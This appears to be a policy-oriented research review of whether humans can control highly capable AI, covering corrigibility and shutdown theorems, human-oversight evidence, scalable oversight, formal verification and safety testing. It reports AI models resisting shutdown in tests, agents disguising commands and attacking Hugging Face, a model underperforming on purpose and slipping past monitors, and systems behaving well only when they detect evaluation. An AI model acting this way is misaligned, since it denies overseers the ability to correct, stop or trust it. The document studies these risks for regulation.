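MIRI doesn't think uncertainty about human wishes solves the problem either. It calls its objection the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain machine defers only because it expects to learn something from people, but a very capable one could learn by watching them instead. Eventually it would learn nothing new from another press of the shutdown button, and it would act like a machine that had been certain from the start. If it foresaw this, it might avoid shutdown now so that it could finish learning and act on what it had learned.

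Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged part of this. In their game, the robot can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. They wrote that a robot with other sources of information might have an incentive to disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

A machine can learn what people want well enough to need no further correction if the possibilities it started with included the right one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the other case with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure about the colour and would take advice on it, but it has no doubts about the paperclips. Milli and colleagues found the same danger on a small scale when their robot's model left something out. The machine's uncertainty therefore has to cover its whole understanding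 of what people value, and nobody has shown how to build that in reliably.

### The shutdown problem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for less than full corrigibility. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems about why this is hard. (To say that an agent "prefers" something here means only that it acts as if it did.)

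According to the first, under some conditions that seem mild, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed.

According to the second, a useful agent can hardly avoid having such a preference. Take a program that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to the short run with three. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can be indifferent about at most six. In at least 30, then, it has a reason to care about the button.

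The third concerns patience, the willingness to give up something now for more later. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to influence the button later. Patience is also a large part of what makes an agent useful.

The theorems are helpful because an agent can avoid their conclusions only by breaking one of their conditions. Thornley is exploring the condition that the agent can compare any two outcomes, which people often can't do. Someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician may still be torn if the doctor's salary rises by £100, in which case she isn't indifferent between the two careers. An agent that similarly can't compare short runs with long ones could prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length but have no preference about when it gets shut down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean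 Utilities* (2025) argues for combining such gaps in an agent's preferences with uncertainty about what humans want.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested the idea in 2026 on agents that collect coins in simple grid games and can step on a button to prolong the game. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the trained agents chose almost at random between shorter and longer games, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. He objects that this is a high "safety tax", because the agents keep choosing at random however many coins the longer game offers. But people could prolong a worthwhile run themselves, and the exercise seems meant to leave that decision to them.

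Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show a danger of catastrophe. He argues that a request to shut down is itself evidence that something is wrong, and that an agent with some concern for people would respond to it. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the theorems as a prediction, but it is less reassuring about an agent whose training failed to give it concern for people.

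Current models mostly respond to such requests, though unevenly. In a later round of Palisade's shutdown tests, which Thorstad describes, the three most capable of 13 models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time without an instruction to allow it. That instruction cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% once the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

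### What the arithmetic leaves out

The worked example assumes the judge's answer is instant and free. If an agent takes 100,000 steps overnight and a person spends one minute on each, the review will take about ten weeks around the clock. Even a perfect judge adds only 1 point to an action's value with the reliable system, compared with 9 with the risky one. Any delay that lowers the value by more than those points cancels the benefit. It therefore makes sense to save human review for actions that could do serious damage, provided people can trust whatever sorts those actions from the rest.

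It also treats *e* as a fixed number, but the machine may be able to change it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a corrigible agent as one that follows its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing her. A system that could talk its overseer into approving everything would bring the value of the veto back down to −1, even though every action would have a human signature on record. The robot in the off-switch game has no motive to do this, because its designers succeeded in making it serve the human.

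Even an honest machine may know things that the person judging it doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that such a machine can have good reason to avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational, and that letting the two communicate a little can make it defer less. When Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues allowed for human error, they also assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. With a superintelligence, people could easily err most when a lot is at stake, because its most consequential proposals might be the hardest to follow.

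The most serious omission is irreversible harm. An average lets ten successes offset one disaster, which is reasonable only if somebody survives to enjoy the successes. Suppose the reliable system takes 1,000 actions and its judge errs 5% of the time. The average value per action is high, at more than 9, but the chance that the judge lets at least one disaster through is about 39%, assuming her errors are independent.

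A worse disaster also changes the option that the veto has to improve on. If the risky system's bad outcome were a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, asking the judge would be better than standing down only if she erred less than 0.9% of the time. Someone could use this reasoning to forbid almost anything by imagining a big enough loss, so the probability needs as much scrutiny as the size. But anyone who accepts that a superintelligence could do irreversible harm on that scale, with a probability near 10%, should want much more than a person with a veto before it acts.

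## Checking whether human oversight works in practice

The value of a veto depends on how often the person who holds it is wrong. Nobody can yet measure that rate for people overseeing a superintelligence, but researchers have spent decades studying how people supervise ordinary machines. Their results give some idea of what a law can reasonably expect of an overseer.

### What an overseer needs

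*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer. She needs causal power, which means she can change what the system does or the effects of what it does. She needs enough knowledge to foresee a risk and choose the action that would avert it. She needs enough self-control to stay attentive and follow through on a decision. And she has to want to do the job properly.

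Any of these can be missing while the others are in place. A stop button may be broken, or a company may routinely ignore the person who presses it. Someone watching a fleet of driverless cars may have good intentions but find the work so dull that her mind wanders. A personnel manager who checks a hiring program for unfairness may also be responsible for the quality of the people hired, and the two duties can conflict.

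The list omits time, but having too little of it undermines the other items. An overseer with three seconds to respond to a warning can't find out what caused it. If she has only a split second to override the system, she can't really override it.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with power, knowledge and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash. A company that puts someone in that position can name an overseer in the accident report, but the oversight probably provides little protection.

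### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns much of this into a legal duty. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as the circumstances call for it, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
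- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

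Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in Article 14. The main gap is the overseer's motive, which the Act addresses only indirectly, through large penalties. They also complain that the article lists concrete requirements, such as a stop button, alongside vague ones, such as understanding the system's limits, so courts will have to work out what "effective" means. Until the courts do, a company could probably tick every item on the list without showing that its overseers catch mistakes.

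Article 14 also has little bearing on the systems that most worry the Statement's signatories. The Act exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market, so Article 14 would probably not have covered the agents OpenAI was still testing when they attacked Hugging Face.

### How well people supervise machines

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies from around the world. Some forbid decisions that a machine makes alone, a rule that an official can satisfy by clicking "accept" every time. Others leave the final decision to a person's discretion. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight. This usually means that people can overrule the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information, though none of the policies defines the term. Green found that the policies rarely cited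 evidence that people could do what the policies required, and that most of the available evidence suggested they couldn't.

The best-known difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. People follow the machine's bad advice (errors of commission) and miss problems it didn't flag (errors of omission). London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, officers arrested a man solely because of a match that was plainly wrong. Training people and telling them to check the machine's output doesn't get rid of the bias, so Article 14's requirement that they be aware of it may achieve little.

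People also err in the other direction. American judges often override a program's recommendation to release a defendant, and they tend to be harsher on black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overruled many of their program's errors.

That evidence predates today's chatbots, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with newer tools. In a randomised experiment it describes, 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers with help from an AI they knew was usually but not always right. It was hard to give them assistance that improved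 their judgement.

The amount of automation bias depends a lot on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the evidence of bias among such experts in other studies was much weaker. So the laboratory results probably exaggerate how careless a radiologist would be with a patient's scan, although few experiments test radiologists who have already read many scans that day.

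### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are quite relevant to human oversight.

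The same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an update called *AutoAnalysis* on 26 October 2026. It covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Both reviews express results as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. A difference of 0.5 means that the average performer in the higher-scoring group does better than about 69% of the other group.

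| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Evidence | 106 experiments, 370 effect sizes | 420 papers, 1,955 effect sizes |
| Person and AI together, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person and AI together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (from 171 effect sizes) |

An AI usually helps a person, but on average the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. The 2024 review found that combining them produced a gain of 0.46 when people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better.

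In one of the experiments, people scored 81% at identifying birds and the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

A superintelligence would by definition outperform its overseer, and adding a person to an AI that does better alone has made results worse. But the experiments mostly measured accuracy or quality on tasks where mistakes did little harm. A reviewer who slightly lowers average performance may still be worth having if she prevents one disaster, as the veto calculation showed. The experimenters also learned afterwards whether the person or the AI was better alone, whereas a hospital buying a new system may have to guess.

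The 2026 update has a weakness too, because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the authors checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check and ask for larger independent audits. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies show the same pattern, which makes a fluke less likely.

### Seventy thousand messages

In most such experiments, people have time to consider each case. The agents in the July 2026 attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A person reading one a minute would need about 146 eight-hour days to finish, so keeping up with the agents would have taken about 30 people reading full time.

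Three people carried out METR's investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. In that time they could have read about an eighth of the messages, and they also had some 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' work. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". They couldn't fully trust the records either, because in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale.

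Routine testing has the same difficulty. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a test in which nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. The test produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, a person would take more than 40 minutes to read one of that length.

An overseer can read a random sample instead, which works well for common faults. If 7% of records contain a certain fault, a sample of 50 will include at least one of them about 97% of the time, though the reader still has to recognise it. Random samples usually miss rare faults. If an agent goes wrong once in 10,000 steps, a reviewer who checks 480 random steps a day has only about a 5% chance of seeing a mistake on any given day. The mistakes people most want to prevent in a very capable system are likely to be rare, and they would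 be even harder to recognise if the system was trying to hide them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known research on how people could oversee AI output, such as code and experiments, at the scale that automated AI research would produce it.

### Using weaker judges to supervise stronger systems

If people can't read everything, they can have AI systems do some of the checking, or arrange the work so that they can judge it without redoing it. Researchers call this scalable oversight, in which weaker judges, human or machine, supervise a more capable system.

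One method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to the same question, taking turns to present evidence and attack each other's claims. A judge who knows less than either system reads the exchange and picks a winner. In training, the winner gets the reward. Irving and his colleagues hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would make honest argument the best way to win.

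In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tried this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews such experiments and notes that judges do worse with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. When the advisers were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. A person who asks one chatbot whether its own plan is safe is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser.

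Debate can fail if a dishonest debater builds an argument with so many steps that even an honest opponent can't find the faulty one. Theorists have worked out conditions under which some forms of debate remain sound despite this, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). The debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge.

Recursive supervision relies on breaking hard questions into easier ones. Suppose an engineer has to decide whether a huge program contains a hidden back door. She splits the problem into questions about separate parts of the program, AI assistants answer them, and she combines their answers into a verdict. Her team then trains a new model to reach such verdicts directly, uses it as her assistant on a harder problem, and repeats the process. In a variant called recursive reward modelling, AI evaluators help to judge the work and other evaluators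 supervise them, but the supervision ultimately rests on human judgement. Both the engineer and her assistants could miss a back door spread across several parts that each look harmless alone. An early assistant's mistake can also carry over into every model trained on its answers.

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker teacher. To test this, researchers can have a small model label a set of examples, with some errors, and train a larger model on those labels. They then compare the larger model's score with its teacher's, and with the score it would reach after training on correct labels. If the teacher scored 60%, the larger model scored 75%, and training on correct labels would have brought it to 90%, the training recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

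In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. A model can therefore outperform its supervisor, but it may also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Better training also doesn't let an overseer see what the system is doing on a particular day.

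The 2026 evidence on these methods is modest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the rewards a weak judge gives after a debate with those it gives after hearing one adviser or seeing only the answer, and finds that debate helps. This result is more useful for training, which can tolerate some wrong rewards, than for deciding whether a system may take an irreversible step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step checking for agents in real use. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

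### How often weaker overseers succeed

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, but concede that there is no agreed measure of either. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to develop one in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Their co-author Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in the answer, but they published their method and listed its limitations.

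The researchers set AI models against each other in four games, with one side as overseer and the other trying to get past it. They measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the opponent's rating is *d* points higher, the overseer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>). This is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% when the overseer is 400 points behind. Each model had a general rating, based on people's comparisons of chatbots' answers, and a separate rating for each role in each game. The researchers could then estimate how much a gain in general ability improved a model's play as overseer and as opponent.

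They used these estimates to study nested oversight. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of an even stronger one. Every step in the chain has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each work 80% of the time works only 51% of the time. The table shows the estimated success rate of the best chain when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

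| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side of an argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the other model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its company in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

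These results shouldn't be read as forecasts for real systems. The researchers told the models to deceive, and deception on instruction may differ from deception that arises in training. In the war game, a second AI decided whether the first had escaped. Many of the hidden faults in the programs would have been obvious to a human reader. The models are also old by now.

The differences between the games may be more useful than the success rates. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra general ability helped overseers more than their opponents, so a company might be able to arrange its checks in ways that favour the overseer. In Backdoor Code, it helped the opponents more, mainly because stronger models were better at producing hidden faults that worked. That is worrying because writing code is one of the main things AI companies now use agents for.

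### When nobody can read the reasoning

METR's investigators could study why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face partly because the agents had written their reasons down. Current models usually write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, in text researchers call the chain of thought. Reading this text gives an overseer some of the knowledge Sterz and colleagues consider essential.

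A model's chain of thought is an incomplete record of its reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The same year, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

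In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this kind of monitoring had become harder. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested.

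OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in harmless-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Its tests also suggest that Astra behaves better overall than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

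If the flagging relied partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the fall in flags could have come from Astra writing down less that was incriminating. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

Some outside experts worry more about Astra's successors. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) describes their concern about "looped" designs, in which a model runs its calculations through the same layers several times before producing a word. More of the model's reasoning can then happen in numbers nobody knows how to read. The experts fear that other companies will copy the technique and take it further, until a model's reasoning is completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

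A legislator who relies on human oversight has good reason to want such a standard. Without one, a company could make its model faster or cheaper and remove much of the information its overseers used, without telling anyone.

### Whether a human in the loop gives false comfort

Green's second criticism is that oversight rules can do harm. They reassure the public that a flawed system is safe because a person is watching it, and they shift blame from the officials who bought it to the junior employee who has to use it. He objects to the Wisconsin court's ruling on COMPAS for this reason. If judges may use its risk scores only for sentences they would have passed anyway, the scores serve no purpose. If the scores do change sentences, the judges' discretion is weak protection against errors in the scores.

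This is a strong objection to treating a person's presence as proof of safety, but a weaker one to carefully designed and tested oversight. People rely on a machine less if they have to reach their own decision before they see its advice, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Practice with a system's errors can help them recognise errors later. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, though they warn that this is only a correlation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about overseers' jobs, recommends giving overseers stimulating work and real autonomy so that they stay alert and care about the result.

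An organisation can also measure how well its overseers perform. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A company could plant known faults among its agents' actions, then count how many its reviewers caught and how many harmless actions they blocked. It would have to run the test at normal working speed, without warning, and on reviewers who had been on shift for hours. Even then, a reviewer who caught 60 out of 60 planted faults might still be missing as many as one in 20.

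Green's own proposal is compatible with this. He would still let governments use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify adopting an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight worked, and then obtain public approval. A law on more powerful AI could likewise give a developer no credit for human oversight until it had published the results of tests of that oversight.

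Testing reviewers with planted faults requires someone who knows what the faults are and what the right answers would be. Companies can do this for a coding agent whose mistakes a good programmer would recognise. For a superintelligent system whose plans nobody can follow, they could test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that people already understand.

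## Judging what would count as a guarantee of control

If a system might make mistakes that its overseers can't recognise, a regulator also needs evidence about the system itself. A developer could offer a mathematical proof, a statistical bound from testing, or a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use. A proof would be the strongest of these, but it is by far the hardest to get.

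### Proving that a system is safe

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only dependable way to control a machine much cleverer than its makers. A superintelligence might talk its way past a guard or find a flaw that testers missed, but it couldn't do something mathematically impossible.

Finding a proof can take years, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a piece of software and a proof that the software meets its requirements. If the AI had cheated, the proof would fail the check.

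Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, combined this idea with several related ones. (Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the 17 authors.) A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, needs three things:

- **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain that description is.
- **A safety specification**, which defines the effects that are acceptable.
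- **A verifier**, which produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump. The world model describes how each dose changes a patient's blood sugar. It can allow for any meal at any time, so it doesn't have to predict when he will eat. The specification might require that the chance of his blood sugar falling dangerously low be less than one in a million per day. The verifier then tries to prove that the AI's dosing meets this specification in every case the model allows. If it succeeds, nobody has to understand how the AI chooses a dose.

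The specification is much harder to write for a general system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on a great many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers could substitute something easier to measure, but a capable system might satisfy the substitute while doing harm, much as the boat-racing program scored points without finishing the race.

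Narrow specifications are more promising. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines for making DNA that provably can't produce certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working after a set time or outside a set area. Even these leave gaps, since a proof about listed pathogens doesn't cover new ones.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, claim to have shown that no such effort can succeed in general. They start from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite of what the method predicted.

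The argument about superintelligence then takes five steps:

1. Suppose somebody has a perfect harm checker. Given any program and any input, it always reports correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program whose fate is unknown, and call it T.
3. Write a new program that runs T and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if T finishes, and not otherwise. So the harm checker's verdict on the new program reveals whether T finishes.
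5. This would work for every T, which Turing proved impossible. So a perfect harm checker can't exist.

The proof is valid, but it is about a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A regulator only needs a checker that never approves a harmful program, even if it also refuses many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping harmful programs and letting all others run, and their theorem depends on the second requirement. A checker that refused everything would be safe but useless, so a cautious checker's value depends on how many useful programs it could approve.

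Some programs could be approved. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that Turing's result doesn't rule out a method that works for some inputs. For example, a program that only prints the numbers from one to ten will clearly finish. Engineers can also write a program with the proof in mind from the start. In HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, they did this for parts of an unmanned helicopter's software. Professional hackers who had control of one part of the helicopter's computer couldn't break into the rest.

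Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such work covers only restricted kinds of program, such as train scheduling, and that people want superintelligence for problems like epidemics and climate change, where the input is the state of the whole world. This is a better argument than the theorem, but it is a practical claim that nobody has proved. It also assumes that the checker has to examine the superintelligence, but if the system proposes a train timetable, a checker could examine just the timetable. Checking only the proposal doesn't help much with an epidemic, because someone would first need a trustworthy model of the disease and of how people would respond to it.

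### A proof about a model of the world

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, so it protects people only as far as the symbols match the world. An insulin pump with a correct safety proof could still harm a patient if an infection changes his response to insulin in a way the proof's model doesn't allow for.

More accurate models would help, but accuracy isn't enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that how well a world model predicts doesn't show whether it is safe. Errors in what the system observes, remembers or carries out can also lead to unsafe decisions. Attackers have even broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips.

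Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so an uncertain model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can read or trust. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires people to write those assumptions down.

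They also show how to allow for a model that is sometimes wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan that is provably safe according to the model is actually safe over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this minimum is about 90% over 1,000 steps, but less than 0.01% over the 100,000 steps an agent might take in a night. To be 99% sure of a safe night, engineers would need an error rate of about 1 in 10 million. These figures are a worst case, since many of the model's errors would do no harm. Engineers could learn the error rate only by comparing the model with the world many times, so the guarantee depends on testing as well as proof.

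### What the research had achieved by late 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is running Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. The programme's original plan, from 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verified what it did.

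In November 2025 David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained to ARIA (2025) why he had stopped a competition for a team to develop specialised machine learning. He expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same abilities, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million to software tools, and later cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems such as factories and power grids.

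His successor, Ammann, writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to verify what AI produces, especially software. Eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, according to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and the code on millions of Android devices.

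Work on containment could be directly useful, because AI agents have repeatedly escaped through ordinary software faults. But proving that a container has no holes of a specified kind is far from proving that the agent inside is safe to let out. Ammann also notes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine very carefully. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that would learn world models suitable for formal checking, but presents this as a vision for future research.

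The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's organisation, is trying something between proof and testing. To find out how often ten dice all come up six, someone could throw them many millions of times and count. Or she could work out from how dice behave that it happens about once in 60 million throws, without ever having seen it. In an overview of the research, a member of ARC describes the hope of similarly analysing a neural network's workings to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, even if no test had ever produced one.

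By mid-2026 ARC had a method that estimated the average output of simple networks more efficiently than running them on samples. However, the method works for networks filled with random numbers, and it is training that makes a network useful or dangerous. To handle a trained network, ARC would have to identify the structure that training had created, and according to the overview, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It had also spent little time on realistic inputs. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critic questions whether an explanation with limited room for detail would include a model's scheming, since scheming might not affect how well the model performs in training. Someone who had returned to ARC claimed in a later reply that the answers were much clearer in 2026, though not necessarily more comforting.

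In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls the work a gamble and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. A legislator writing a law now can reasonably demand proofs for some components, such as the software that isolates a model or shuts it down, but not a proof that a superintelligence as a whole would be safe.

### Counting clean trials

A developer without a proof can run the system many times and count the failures. If the system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after *n* trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

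To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. For an irreversible disaster, a regulator might want more than 95% confidence, and reaching 99.9% takes about 6.9 million trials without a failure.

Current tests are much smaller. Even if OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 coding tasks had produced no misbehaviour, it would have shown only that the rate was below about 1 in 18,000. If an agent normally works unsupervised for a week, each trial should also last a week. With 10,000 copies running at once, three million such trials would take nearly six years.

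The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that has covered a million miles safely. If other drivers learn that it always gives way and start cutting in front of it, the record no longer applies. OpenAI tested ChatGPT's underlying model for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. After incidents with a long-running model in July 2026, OpenAI wrote that evaluations should match real deployment in the kinds of task and their length. The company built new tests from the failures it had seen and found that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in use.

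That works for failures a company survives and can study. Superintelligence would change the world as it spread, so the developer would have to test the system for conditions that didn't exist yet.

### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests because the company had programmed them to detect laboratory tests and cut emissions during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would only have made regulators more confident, wrongly, that the cars met the limits. An AI system could learn to behave well only during tests, without anybody programming it to, if good behaviour in tests earned a reward or got the system released.

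Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. The same year, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of the conversations in one automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. This figure doesn't count any unstated suspicion.

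Those models are now old, and Christiano writes that current systems are "already fully aware that they are being evaluated", though he doesn't give a measured rate. He worries that a system that wanted to be used as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned, and would then do better in evaluations than an honest system with visible faults.

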